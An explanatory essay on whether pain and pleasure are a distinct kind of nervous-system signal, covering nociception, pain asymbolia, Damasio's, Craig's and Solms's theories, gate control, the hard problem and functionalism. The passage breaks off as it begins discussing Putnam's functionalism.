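# Feelings and Signals: Whether Pain and Pleasure Are a Distinct Kind of Signal, and What Makes Them Good or Bad

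## What signals, pains and feelings are

Pain and pleasure are experiences that feel bad or good. They depend on signals in the nervous system. A signal is a physical state that carries information about something and affects what a system does next. Many other signals are not felt. When blood pressure drops, for example, sensors in the artery walls fire less and the brainstem speeds up the heart, usually without the person noticing. Philosophers, neuroscientists and learning theorists disagree about what distinguishes feelings from unfelt signals. Some think feelings are a special kind of signal. Others think they are ordinary signals with a particular role, or that the difference depends on what the signal represents, on one quantity that the brain computes, or on whether the system keeps track of its own states.

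### From a hot pan to a felt pain

Suppose someone puts a hand on a hot pan. The heat sets off nociceptors, nerve cells with endings in the skin that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. Their impulses travel up the arm to the spinal cord, where the signal takes two routes. On the short route, cells in the cord activate the muscles that bend the arm, pulling the hand off the pan. This withdrawal reflex can run without the brain. The long route goes up the cord to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and on to several areas of the cortex. The person feels pain at some point along this route, usually when the hand is already moving.

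Every step before the last can happen without being felt. People with a complete break in the spinal cord may still pull a foot back from a pinprick they cannot feel. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) points out that nociceptors keep firing under general anaesthesia, but their signal no longer changes what the brain does. Throughout the day, healthy people also respond to signals they don't feel. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review of the neurobiology of pain, gives the example of automatic posture changes that protect the body from injury.

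Researchers distinguish nociception, the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage, from pain, which is an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition most clinicians follow, calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. The definition therefore covers pain in people who have no injury.

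Phantom limb pain, in which an amputee can feel severe pain in a missing hand, is the standard example of pain that doesn't start where it is felt. No receptor in that hand can be firing, so the activity behind the pain has to start further along the pathway to the brain. Damage can also occur without pain. Brain tissue has no nociceptors, and Balduzzi notes that a stroke can destroy a large region of cortex painlessly, while a small lesion on the pathways that carry signals from the body can cause agony. Pain doesn't require outward behaviour either. A patient who wakes during surgery while a drug blocks the muscles cannot move but can suffer acutely.

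### Valence, arousal and intensity

A feeling is a state that is consciously experienced. Having a burnt hand or being hungry feels like something, but as far as anyone can tell, a person feels nothing when the body corrects its blood pressure. Pain, hunger and blood-pressure control all involve interoception, a system's sensing of its own internal condition, so interoception alone is not enough to make a feeling.

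Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. It differs from arousal, which is how stirred up a person is. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while gloom is unpleasant but involves hardly any arousal. Valence also differs from the intensity of a sensation. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) explained this to their patient with a standard comparison to a radio, in which a listener rates how loud the sound is separately from how much it bothers them. Similarly, a second bowl of soup can taste as salty as the first but much less pleasant.

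Pleasure has a similar make-up to pain. *Pain and Pleasure* (Aydede, 2023) defines a sensory pleasure as a sensation plus positive affect, "affect" being a common word for valence. Unlike pain, pleasure has no specialised receptors, and it can attach to a taste, a smell, a sight or a touch. On this account, the opposite of pleasure is displeasure in general, including bad smells and sudden loud noises, and pain is the kind of displeasure that has its own sensory system.

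Valence can also come from how a person interprets a sensation. Aydede imagines someone with lymph cancer in remission who presses on a sore spot under the arm and finds a lump. The pressure hurts briefly, and then the person feels a sickening dread. Clinicians call the brief hurt primary affect and the dread secondary affect. A treatment could relieve the dread without relieving the hurt.

Wanting is the pull to obtain something, and liking is the pleasure taken in it. They usually go together, but an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The functional role of a state is what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Injury typically causes pain, which in turn causes withdrawal, a wish for the pain to stop, and later caution around whatever caused the injury. Much of the dispute about feelings is over whether having that role is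 enough to make a state a pain, or whether something more is required.

### Pain asymbolia

In 1968 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurologist Kenneth Casey proposed that pain has three distinct components. The sensory component covers where the pain is, how strong it is, what it is like and when it comes and goes. The affective and motivational component covers its unpleasantness and the drive to do something about it. The cognitive component covers the influence of past experience and present judgement. In a burn all three occur together, so it is hard to tell from ordinary experience whether they are separate.

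The best-known evidence that feeling pain and minding it are separate comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with brain damage report pain but seem not to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a review, counts about 30 reported cases.

The most careful study is *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988). It included only alert, cooperative patients with no dementia or psychiatric history who could perceive pain but reacted too little or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Six people qualified. According to *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023), the examiners applied painful heat, bent joints too far, squeezed calf muscles and Achilles tendons, and pricked and pinched the skin. They also pretended they were about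 to slap or punch the patients or stick needles in their eyes. The patients barely flinched. None complained or got angry, and some laughed. But their heart rate and sweating rose as they would in anyone else.

Three of the six patients also took a test with electric shocks of increasing strength. They first called the shocks painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference that Berthier and colleagues did not find significant. The clearer difference was in the range between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one, which was over 600 per cent greater in the patients. These results are weak evidence for the usual conclusion that such patients recognise pain at the normal point but do not mind it. The three patients' average pain threshold was about 30 per cent higher than the healthy group's, and a sample that small was unlikely to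 detect a moderate loss of sensation.

Some patients have reported pain that did not seem to bother them. In a 1937 report by Otto Pötzl and Stengel, one patient said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". One of Schilder and Stengel's patients laughed contentedly, said that it hurt, and held the hand out further towards the examiner.

Four of Berthier's patients had damage on the left side of the brain and two on the right. The damage varied in extent but always included the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. Berthier and colleagues suggested that it had cut the connections between the sensory areas and the limbic system, a group of structures important for emotion. The philosopher Nikola Grahek took up this idea in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007), which made the condition famous among philosophers. In his view, the sensory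 part of the pain survives but the unpleasant part is gone.

### Klein's rival reading

Grahek's reading does not easily explain how much else these patients ignore. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) collects reports of patients who put their fingers in flames and one who jammed objects into her own eyelids. They did not react when examiners threatened them with hammers and knives. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry and failed to get out of the way. A missing ingredient in pain does not explain this, because nobody has to be in pain to jump clear of a lorry. Even people born unable to feel pain try to avoid injuries they can see coming.

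*What pain asymbolia really shows*, by Colin Klein, another philosopher, concludes that people with pain asymbolia have lost a more general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. On this view, their pain is intact, but they have changed. Klein's wider theory is that pains are commands from the body, and his blog post *Imperativism* compares these patients' pains to the edicts of a deposed king, which are still issued but which nobody obeys.

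Bain accepts the loss of care but doubts that it is enough. If the pain were as unpleasant as ever, it should make patients pull away whether or not they care about their bodies, and they should not say that it doesn't bother them. Bain's own proposal combines the two readings: patients stop caring about their bodies, so bodily damage no longer strikes them as bad, and the pain therefore stops being unpleasant. This explains both the laughter and the lorry, but it depends on the disputed theory that for a pain to be unpleasant is for it to represent damage to the body as bad.

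Two details are hard for every account to explain. The first is that at least one patient still got thirsty and drank, which is odd in a person who has stopped caring about the body. Bain suggests that care about damage and care about the body's needs may be separate. The second is the missing withdrawal reflex. The spinal cord can produce this reflex by itself, so damage to the cortex should not abolish it unless the brain also influences the cord. The brain does influence the cord, but this makes a patient's failure to flinch weaker evidence about what the patient feels than it first appears.

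### Whether the patients feel pain at all

Griffith and Kind think that both camps have trusted the case reports too much. Schilder and Stengel's patient said that a prick hurt when the examiner asked her whether it did, which is a leading question. She then said that she did not know what it was, and that maybe it was her heart. Two patients in a 1948 study insisted that a pin did not hurt even when it drew blood. Many of the patients also had aphasia, a language impairment that can include trouble understanding words, so it is hard to know what they meant by "hurt". Griffith and Kind conclude that the patients notice harmful stimuli without suffering from them, but that nobody has shown that what they notice is pain. They also argue that if pain by its nature has both a sensory and an unpleasant part, then an experience with only the sensory part is not a pain.

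The logical objection is the weaker one. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, answer that pain may be a kind whose members share most of their features, though no single feature is necessary, much as a person on dialysis with no kidneys is still human. They concede that the evidence comes from rare and ambiguous cases, but reply that some patients had no aphasia and did describe pain, and that in neuropsychology one rigorous case is enough to show that two abilities can separate. They add that patients who never call anything painful may have been misdiagnosed. This is a fair defence of the category, but it depends on having a rigorous case, and the reports from the 1920s and 1930s are not rigorous.

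The anatomical evidence is weaker still. Feinstein and colleagues tested Roger, a man who had lost 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex (another area often linked to the unpleasantness of pain) and his whole amygdala to a viral infection. Roger put a hand in ice water four times. His ratings reached the top of the scale on three trials and 8.7 out of 10 on the fourth, and he pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. So a person can find pain extremely unpleasant with almost no insula. Feinstein and colleagues also note that no study had replicated asymbolia after insula damage, and that the lesions in Berthier's patients often spread into neighbouring areas. Berthier's group saw their patients soon after a stroke, whereas Roger fell ill at 28 and took these tests at 55, so other parts of his brain may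 have taken over by then. Even so, the evidence doesn't establish that the unpleasantness of pain is located in the insula.

Other evidence for the separation is more common but less clear. Patients on morphine often say that the pain is still there but they no longer care about it. Klein had this experience at 13 with a badly fractured ankle, and recalls in *Imperativism* that the pain seemed to be down in his ankle and to have nothing to do with him. He also stopped caring about much else, which fits his theory, but reports from people on a large dose of morphine are not fully reliable. People with chronic pain once gave similar reports after lobotomies, but they still winced at new pains, so the operation may have stopped them dreading pain without stopping it from hurting.

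*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a possible example of the opposite case, unpleasantness without the sensation of pain. After a stroke, a 57-year-old man found laser pulses on his skin unpleasant but could not say where or what the sensation was. Duval and Klein note that many readers take this for ordinary pain that the man could not locate. None of these cases is clear-cut, but unpleasantness can also change in everyday life while a sensation stays equally strong. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the sensation and unpleasantness of pain can vary separately, but leaves open whether either can occur entirely alone.

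### Three separate questions

A signal can carry information about damage and cause a useful movement without being a feeling. Nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, can do both without being felt under anaesthesia and below a break in the spinal cord.

If some people feel pain and do not mind it, then explaining why a signal is felt would not explain what makes the feeling good or bad.

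How could a system know that it has a feeling? Schilder and Stengel's patient said that a pinprick hurt but that she did not know what it was. She may have felt a pain that she could not identify, or she may have detected the pinprick without feeling pain and used the closest word she had.

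## The case that feelings are a distinct kind of signal

Blood-pressure control and the pain of a burn both depend on nerve signals, but only the burn hurts. One explanation is that felt signals differ physically from unfelt ones, perhaps in the fibres they travel along, the route they take or the chemicals they use. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, the neuroanatomist Bud Craig and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have each defended a version of this idea. Separately, some philosophers claim that the hurt of a pain is a quality that no account of its causes and effects can capture. The two claims are independent. Even if every feeling were shown to travel in one type of nerve fibre, a philosopher could still ask why activity in that fibre hurts.

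### Damasio's unmyelinated fibres

Many nerve fibres are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up impulses and seals the fibre off from its surroundings. Fibres that carry signals from inside the body usually have little or none. Damasio and his colleague Gil Carvalho thought this needed explaining, because keeping the body's chemistry within safe limits is urgent and slow fibres seem poorly suited to it. Very thin fibres may benefit too little from myelin to justify making it, but Damasio and Carvalho preferred the idea that myelin would block something useful these fibres do, and that the same thing makes feelings possible. USC Dornsife's *feelings program*, the research group's description of its own work, adds two more factors, which are signalling that bypasses the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell normally passes a signal to the next, and gaps in the barrier between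 blood and brain.

*The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this case. A myelinated fibre is exposed to its surroundings only at small gaps in the myelin, so it passes an impulse on almost unaltered. A bare fibre can respond to chemicals anywhere along its length, including substances released by nearby tissue. Bare fibres are also packed together in bundles, where the electric field around one may change how readily its neighbours fire, an effect called ephaptic coupling. In addition, a few areas connected to the brainstem's body-sensing centres lack the blood–brain barrier, which keeps much of what is in the blood away from brain cells. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio call the resulting signals "analogue" because they vary smoothly, whereas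 the all-or-nothing impulses of myelinated fibres are closer to digital signals.

Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, trace feelings, and so consciousness, mainly to the mixing of the body with the nerves that report on it. When a person sees a tree, the tree stays outside and the brain forms an image of it. When the body is short of water, its altered chemistry acts directly on the nerve cells that sense it, and the nervous system acts back on the body. Their example is a serious injury, to which the nervous system responds with pain and also with chemicals that reduce the pain. Bacteria and plants also detect and respond to things, but on this view they feel nothing, because they have no nervous system to represent the state they are in.

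The proposal fits some feelings very well. The feeling of being ill with an infection is slow, diffuse and persistent, and it gets worse as the infection does, as one would expect if it came from a continuous reading of the body's chemistry. The proposal would also change some arguments about who can feel. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) use it to argue that the late myelination of the cortex is no reason to deny feeling to a fetus in the third trimester, since they think the brainstem systems that matter would not need myelin. Singer and Damasio also think current artificial intelligence is badly suited to modelling feelings, because most neural networks work with rapid, discrete signals.

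Much of the mechanism is still conjecture. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that nobody has confirmed ephaptic coupling in the interoceptive system and few studies have identified the chemicals involved. One study they cite found ephaptic coupling elsewhere, among large neurons in the cerebellum. People who lose much of the cerebellum move clumsily but still feel pain, so this coupling can evidently occur without contributing much to feeling.

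### Craig's pathway for the state of the body

Craig distinguished feelings from other signals by the route they take. He thought that pain reaches the brain by a separate pathway from fine touch. This pathway begins in lamina I, the outermost layer of the part of the spinal cord where fine fibres from the skin, muscles and organs end. Different cells there respond to pinpricks or damaging heat, to cooling, to chemicals that cause itch, and to the by-products of hard-working muscle. In Craig's account, their signals pass through the thalamus to the back of the insula, which holds a map of the body's condition. The front of the insula draws on this map, and Craig proposed that conscious feelings arise there. He classed pain with hunger and thirst as a "homeostatic emotion", a sensation that comes with a drive to put something right.

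The claim about the insula has not held up well. In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, Solms and Panksepp (2012) describe an interview, presented by Damasio, with a patient who had lost the whole insula on both sides to a viral infection. Asked what he would say if told that his mind was somebody else's, the patient asked when the transplant had been. His reply is evidence of an intact sense of self but tells us little about pain, for which Roger's reaction to ice water is better evidence. Solms and Panksepp accept that the insula processes some bodily feelings, such as disgust, but deny that the feeling subject comes from it.

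Craig could be right that pain has its own pathway in the spinal cord even if he is wrong about the insula.

### Dedicated lines or a gate

That question is much older than Craig's work. In the 1890s the physiologist Max von Frey mapped tiny spots on the skin where a fine bristle caused pain, and concluded that pain has its own receptors and nerves. His opponents thought pain came from the pattern or the total amount of activity in nerves that also serve other senses. Von Frey's view became the standard textbook view, and by the 1950s students learned that a pain pathway ran from the skin to a pain centre in the brain.

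Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall argued against this view in 1965. A fixed pathway from injury to pain could not easily explain why some badly wounded soldiers asked for no morphine, or why a light touch can be agonising after nerve damage. Their alternative, gate control theory, proposed a variable gate in the spinal cord. Thick fibres that carry touch and thin fibres that carry injury signals both connect to transmission cells, which send signals up to the brain. Both also connect to small inhibitory cells. Thick fibres excite the inhibitory cells, which quieten the transmission cells and close the gate, while thin fibres suppress the inhibitory cells and open it. The brain can also adjust the gate. Pain starts when the output of the transmission cells passes a critical level. This would explain why rubbing a bumped elbow helps, since rubbing activates the thick fibres.

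Later research supported parts of both views. In the late 1960s Edward Perl and colleagues recorded from nerve fibres that respond only to stimuli strong enough to threaten damage, and in 1970 he and a colleague reported cells in lamina I that respond in much the same way, so specialised lines do exist. Melzack and Wall were wrong about some of the wiring, including how thin fibres affect the inhibitory cells, but they were right that touch can inhibit pain in the spinal cord and that the brain regulates what gets through.

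One of Craig's own experiments shows how specialised lines can combine. In 1994 he and Catherine Bushnell used a grill of alternating bars at 20 °C and 40 °C. Neither temperature hurts by itself, but people who put a hand across the bars feel a burning pain, rather like that of extreme cold. Recordings from the spinal cords of cats suggested a reason. The warm bars reduced the activity of cells that respond to cooling, and those cells normally restrain the effect of others that respond to pinching, heat and painful cold. The pain depends on the balance between lines, and no single line signals damage, because there is none. This makes it harder to say that a signal is painful because of the fibre that carries it.

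### Fast pain and unfelt regulation

A stubbed toe can hurt twice, with a sharp pain almost at once and a dull or burning one about a second later. The sharp pain travels along thinly myelinated A-delta fibres, which conduct at perhaps 15 metres per second and cover the roughly one metre from toe to spinal cord in less than a tenth of a second. The second pain travels along unmyelinated C-fibres, which conduct at about one metre per second. Researchers can separate the two pains. Pressure on a nerve blocks the myelinated fibres first, so the sharp pain disappears and the burning one remains, while a weak dose of local anaesthetic tends to remove the burning pain first.

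The sharp pain is a feeling too, just like the burning one, so pain doesn't require fibres with no myelin at all. Singer and Damasio's account allows for this by including lightly myelinated fibres. But in 2019 Saad Nagi, Håkan Olausson and colleagues found nociceptors in human skin that conduct about as fast as the thick fibres for touch, and people felt pain when these nociceptors were stimulated electrically. If the fastest and best-insulated fibres can also produce pain, the amount of myelin doesn't separate the fibres that produce feelings from those that don't.

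Conversely, unmyelinated fibres clearly don't always carry feelings. The vagus nerve connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut. According to Singer and Damasio, about 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, and in mammals around 80 per cent have no myelin. Some of these signals contribute to nausea, breathlessness or fullness after a meal, but many of the others help control the heart, breathing and digestion without the person noticing. An octopus's optic nerve also has no myelin, and few people would call its vision a bodily feeling.

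Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus nerve mainly carries signals about the body's normal functioning, while pathways through the spinal cord carry urgent alarms about injury and disease. If so, the difficulty is greater, because the nerve that best fits their description of slow, continuous signalling mostly handles regulation that we don't feel, while pain, one of the clearest examples of a feeling, arrives by the route where timing matters most.

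Damasio thinks feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, and he does not claim that every signal in a bare fibre is felt. He and Carvalho suggested that a small disturbance activates a few fibres and is corrected unconsciously, while a large one activates many more and becomes conscious. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it implies that a felt signal and an unfelt one can travel in the same fibre by the same means. They differ in how much activity there is and what it sets off in the brain.

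A functionalist, who thinks that a state is a pain because of its causes and effects, can accept most of Damasio's physiology. Bare fibres let the brain follow many slowly changing quantities at once, but the functionalist would say that any other material that did the same job would serve as well. To resist this, Damasio has to show that the physical mixing of nerve and body matters in itself. Carvalho and Damasio argue for something like this in *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), writing that direct interaction between nervous and other tissue can "plausibly explain" why feelings are subjective and have qualities, but they have not explained how. Liver cells and blood vessels also exchange chemicals with the tissue around them, and nobody thinks this makes the liver feel. Still, the functionalist reply does not establish that the material is irrelevant. All the creatures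 we are confident can feel are made of much the same stuff, so we have no case in which the organisation stays the same and the material changes.

### Solms on messages and states

Solms looks for the difference in the brain's chemistry. Some signals pass between particular nerve cells in thousandths of a second and carry detailed information, such as where an edge lies in the visual field. Small groups of cells, many of them in the brainstem, also release chemicals called neuromodulators over wide areas. These include serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, and they alter how strongly other cells respond. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* explains that their effects start slowly and can last for seconds, minutes or longer. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes how they can turn a local event into a change in how the brain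 processes whatever comes next.

Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp distinguish between objects and states of consciousness. The cortex represents objects, including a person's own hand when they look at it. The upper brainstem and the arousal systems produce states of the person looking, and these states feel good or bad. Solms and Panksepp compare them to a page on which the brain writes its perceptions. A bad mood, for instance, needn't be about anything, but it affects how everything else seems.

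Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, collects evidence linking consciousness and feeling to the brainstem. Damage to two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem reliably abolishes consciousness. Electrical stimulation in the same region has caused a patient with no psychiatric illness to become suddenly depressed and suicidal until the stimulation stopped. The drugs that psychiatrists use most for depression, anxiety and psychosis act on neuromodulators that come from the brainstem. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of children with hydranencephaly, who lose nearly all of their cortex before birth. He saw the children laugh, fuss and arch their backs, and some had a favourite toy or tune.

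These findings make it hard to treat the brainstem as a mere on-off switch, since stimulating it can change what a person feels as well as how awake they are. Sal-Sarria and colleagues add that damage confined to the periaqueductal grey, a region in the middle of the upper brainstem, can abolish emotional expression in an animal that remains awake. But none of this proves that feelings occur in the brainstem alone. A lesion that abolishes consciousness shows only that the tissue is necessary, and an electrode there also affects everything connected to it. The children cannot say what they feel. Times Higher Education's review of *The Hidden Spring* agrees with Solms that nobody should assume they are unconscious, but calls it a leap to assume they are conscious, and points out that activity in cortical networks is the best guide to recovery from coma. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural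 Circuits of Interoception*, also describe an extensive role for the cortex in recognising the body's internal states.

The line between chemicals that carry messages and chemicals that set the brain's state is also less clear than Solms's argument requires. *Neuromodulatory systems* reports that all known neurotransmitters take part in neuromodulation, and *Neuromodulation and a Reconceptualization of Autism Spectrum Disorders* adds that neuromodulators can excite or inhibit cells directly, as ordinary transmitters do, so a single substance can do both jobs. Biologists first worked out many of the principles of neuromodulation in crabs and lobsters, where neuromodulators adjust, among other things, a network of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach. Hardly anyone thinks that this network has feelings of its own, even if the whole animal does.

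Solms supports the case with an account of what feelings do, as well as with chemistry. The body normally balances oxygen and carbon dioxide automatically, but when someone is trying to escape a burning building, no reflex can determine which way to turn. The feeling of suffocation grows as the air gets worse and fades as it improves, so the person can use it to choose a direction. Solms thinks that feelings differ in quality for a similar reason. An animal that is moderately afraid and extremely sleepy can't add the two needs together and act on the total, because sleeping might get it killed. It has to keep its needs separate and decide which comes first.

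This is a good explanation of why an animal would need such states, but it explains them by what they do. In a footnote to an earlier paper on the theory's mathematics, Solms and Friston acknowledge that their argument rests on a type of functionalism. They think an explanation of valence can still escape a difficulty that defeats other functional explanations. A brain can process an image without anyone seeing anything, but Solms asks, "How can you have a feeling without feeling it?"

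Whether feelings are a distinct kind of signal depends partly on what "feeling" means. A feeling is felt by definition, but a state might do everything that Solms assigns to feelings without being felt. A 2005 experiment by Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger gives some reason to think this possible. They showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to be noticed. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no difference in mood. Either their reports missed a faint feeling, or a positive or negative reaction changed their behaviour without being felt.

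### Why we feel and do not merely do

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that even a complete account of what the brain does would not explain why its activity comes with experience. He called this the hard problem of consciousness. Harnad (2011) raises the same problem in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, using the example of a hand in a fire. He argues that noticing the injury and acting on it need only a mechanism, which could detect the damage, pull the hand out, remember the fire and avoid it in future, and even talk about what happened. If a mechanism does all of this, it is hard to see what the pain contributes.

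Harnad then imagines a robot that behaves just like a person for a whole lifetime and also copies the internal workings of a brain. He sets aside how we could tell whether it feels and supposes that it does. An explanation of its mechanism would account for everything it does, and the same explanation would fit a robot that felt nothing. Feelings could have a place in the explanation if they were an extra force that moved matter, but there is no evidence of such a force, and the known physical forces seem to be enough without it.

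Saul Kripke gave a related argument in *Naming and Necessity*, which began as lectures in 1970. His example was the theory that pain is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that carry slow pain. He compared this with the scientific finding that heat is the motion of molecules. When we seem to imagine heat without that motion, Kripke argued, we are imagining something else that gives us the sensation of heat. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. If we can imagine the feeling without the fibres firing, we have imagined pain without the firing. Kripke was arguing against identifying pain with a brain state, but the argument also applies to identifying it with a functional role.

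Functionalists, whose view David Lewis and Hilary Putnam worked out with precise definitions of mental states, reply that Harnad has counted one thing as two. If a pain is a state with certain causes and effects, explaining those causes and effects also explains the pain. Similarly, once biologists have explained how an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces, they don't also have to explain why it is alive. The feeling also needs no force of its own, since it has the effects of the physical state that plays the pain's causal role.

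Harnad's point about forces is a bigger problem for people who think that the hurt is something extra. If physical causes are enough to produce every movement, then an extra quality plays no part in making anyone say "ouch", or in making a philosopher write that pain has a quality science leaves out.

The comparison with life is imperfect, though, because someone who knows enough about a cell's chemistry can work out that it will grow and divide, but nobody has shown how to work out from pain's causes and effects that it must feel awful. A functionalist can say we have discovered that pain is a functional role, as we discovered that water is H2O. But the fact that water is H2O explains why it is liquid and why ice floats, while the claim that pain is a functional role has not yet explained why pain feels the way it does.

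Solms also answers that critics ask more of a theory of feeling than of other biological theories. He concedes that some unfelt mechanism might have done the same job, but animals can also get about without legs, and this is no objection to the biology of legs. This answers one part of Harnad's question, because an evolved solution does not have to be the only possible one, and whether a painless warning would have worked as well is a separate matter. But anyone who understands how a leg is built can see how it makes walking possible, while the step from the mechanism of pain to the feeling is still in dispute.

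In *Valence*, Barlassina thinks a theory of information in the mind can explain what unpleasantness is, but he is unsure what unpleasantness is for. We already act on some urges that feel neither good nor bad, and he is puzzled that we did not evolve to rely on those alone.

### A creature that enjoys the fire it avoids

John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that two people might see colours differently without ever finding out. A violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to the other, yet both would use the same colour words and sort flowers in the same way. Some philosophers have asked whether pain and pleasure could be swapped like this too. A creature with swapped feelings would snatch its hand from a flame, cry out, nurse the burn and stay away from fires afterwards, but the flame would feel to it as a warm bath feels to us. If such a creature is possible, its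 state has the causes and effects of pain but feels good, so causes and effects don't determine whether a feeling is pleasant.

Inverted pleasure is much harder to imagine than inverted colour. Seeing red doesn't in itself make a person do anything, so we can easily imagine colours being swapped without any change in behaviour. Pleasure and pain seem to include an urge to prolong or end the experience. As Barlassina points out, someone with a twisted ankle wants the ankle to heal but also wants the pain itself to stop. A creature with inverted pleasure and pain would have to enjoy scorching heat while wanting the experience to end, dreading its return, and sincerely describing it as horrible. Either it is wrong about how its own experience feels for its whole life, or it is hard to see how it enjoys anything. Austen Clark's *Painfulness Is Not a Quale* (2005) also denies that painfulness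 is the same kind of quality as a colour.

Liking and behaviour do not always match in real animals. Barlassina describes rats with damage to part of the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Their facial reactions suggested that they still enjoyed the taste of salt, but they refused any solution with more than 0.2 per cent of it. This is about as close as any laboratory has come to the inverted creature, but it is not very close, because the state still had some of its usual effects. Experimenters could detect the mismatch only because the rats' faces still reacted in the way that goes with pleasure. A complete inversion would leave no trace in behaviour, reports or any other effect, so no experiment could support it.

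Functionalists can fairly say that the inverted creature, which enjoys states that play the role of pain, is probably incoherent. But this doesn't show that a pleasant feeling is nothing more than its role. A creature that feels nothing, but whose states have all the right causes and effects, is easier to imagine because it has no enjoyment that conflicts with its behaviour. The difficulty of imagining inversion may show only that a state with the role of pain must feel bad if it is felt at all. We would still need to explain why it is felt.

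### James's argument from the fit between pain and harm

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that feelings affect behaviour. He was responding to Thomas Huxley, who had compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work but doesn't help pull the train. James's evidence was that harmful things such as burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while beneficial ones such as eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings affect behaviour. For example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water would die within minutes. But if feelings have no effects, selection cannot favour the useful ones, because animals that found burning pleasant would run from fire as fast as any others and have just as many young.

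James acknowledged exceptions to the fit, such as drunkenness. The exceptions mostly support his case, because feelings seem to match the threats that animals faced often enough for natural selection to act on. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood causes an overwhelming need to breathe, but carbon monoxide can kill people without causing this need. Holding one's breath or being trapped underwater has threatened animals for hundreds of millions of years, while lethal carbon monoxide has been rare for most of that time.

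Someone who agrees with Huxley could reply that perhaps, by a law of nature, brain states that cause avoidance also produce unpleasant feelings. Selection would then favour the right brain states, and the right feelings would accompany them. This explains why feelings fit behaviour, but only by assuming a very convenient law, since a law that paired avoidance with delight would have led to the same behaviour.

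In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), Hedda Hassel Mørch points out that James's argument needs more than the claim that feelings have effects. Pain might cause avoidance only because of a law that could have been different. Under another law, pleasure would cause avoidance, and natural selection would have given us pleasure when we burn ourselves. Mørch therefore proposes that pain makes us try to escape because of how it feels, and that a feeling of that nature could not have attracted us instead. On this view, selection attached pain to burns because no pleasant feeling would have made us avoid them.

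Philip Goff draws a broader conclusion from the same puzzle in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). He asks why creatures respond sensibly to their experiences, seeking what feels good and avoiding what feels bad, when evolution requires only useful behaviour. He suggests that even the basic constituents of matter have some disposition to respond rationally to experience, as part of his argument that the universe has a purpose. The fit between pain and harm is thin evidence for such large claims, particularly as the argument assumes that feelings could have failed to match behaviour.

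A functionalist denies this. The fit James described has two parts, and the functionalist explains them separately. Creatures avoid what hurts because causing avoidance is part of what pain is. Burns and wounds hurt, and warm food does not, because natural selection connected the avoidance system to things that did damage. This explanation needs no special law or rational matter, and it is simpler than those offered by Mørch and Goff. It also preserves James's conclusion that feelings have effects.

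But the first part follows from the functionalist's definition of unpleasantness, which the other side disputes. The functionalist holds that a state is unpleasant because it makes a creature try to get away from it, while Mørch holds that the creature tries to get away because the state is unpleasant. Ordinary behaviour fits both accounts equally well. A clear case of someone whose pain felt as awful as ever, but who had no inclination to escape it or make it stop, would be a problem for both. Pain asymbolia might have been that case, but the patients who described their pain said it didn't bother them.

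## The case that feelings are ordinary signals in a particular role

If fibres, routes and chemicals do not separate felt signals from unfelt ones, the difference may lie in what the signals do. A drop in blood pressure changes the heart rate and usually little else that the person could notice. A burn takes over a person's attention, makes them want relief and changes how they handle pans for years. Functionalists think a state with enough causes and effects of this kind is a pain, whatever it is made of. Similarly, anything that keeps a door shut until someone uses the right key or code is a lock, whether it works by brass levers or an electromagnet.

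### Putnam's hypothesis

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed functionalism as an empirical hypothesis. He compared it to the discovery that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. People knew that stoves were hot long before they knew about molecules, so "temperature" and "molecular energy" are different concepts, but they turned out to refer to the same thing. Putnam thought pain could likewise turn out to be a functional state, even though nobody means that by the word.

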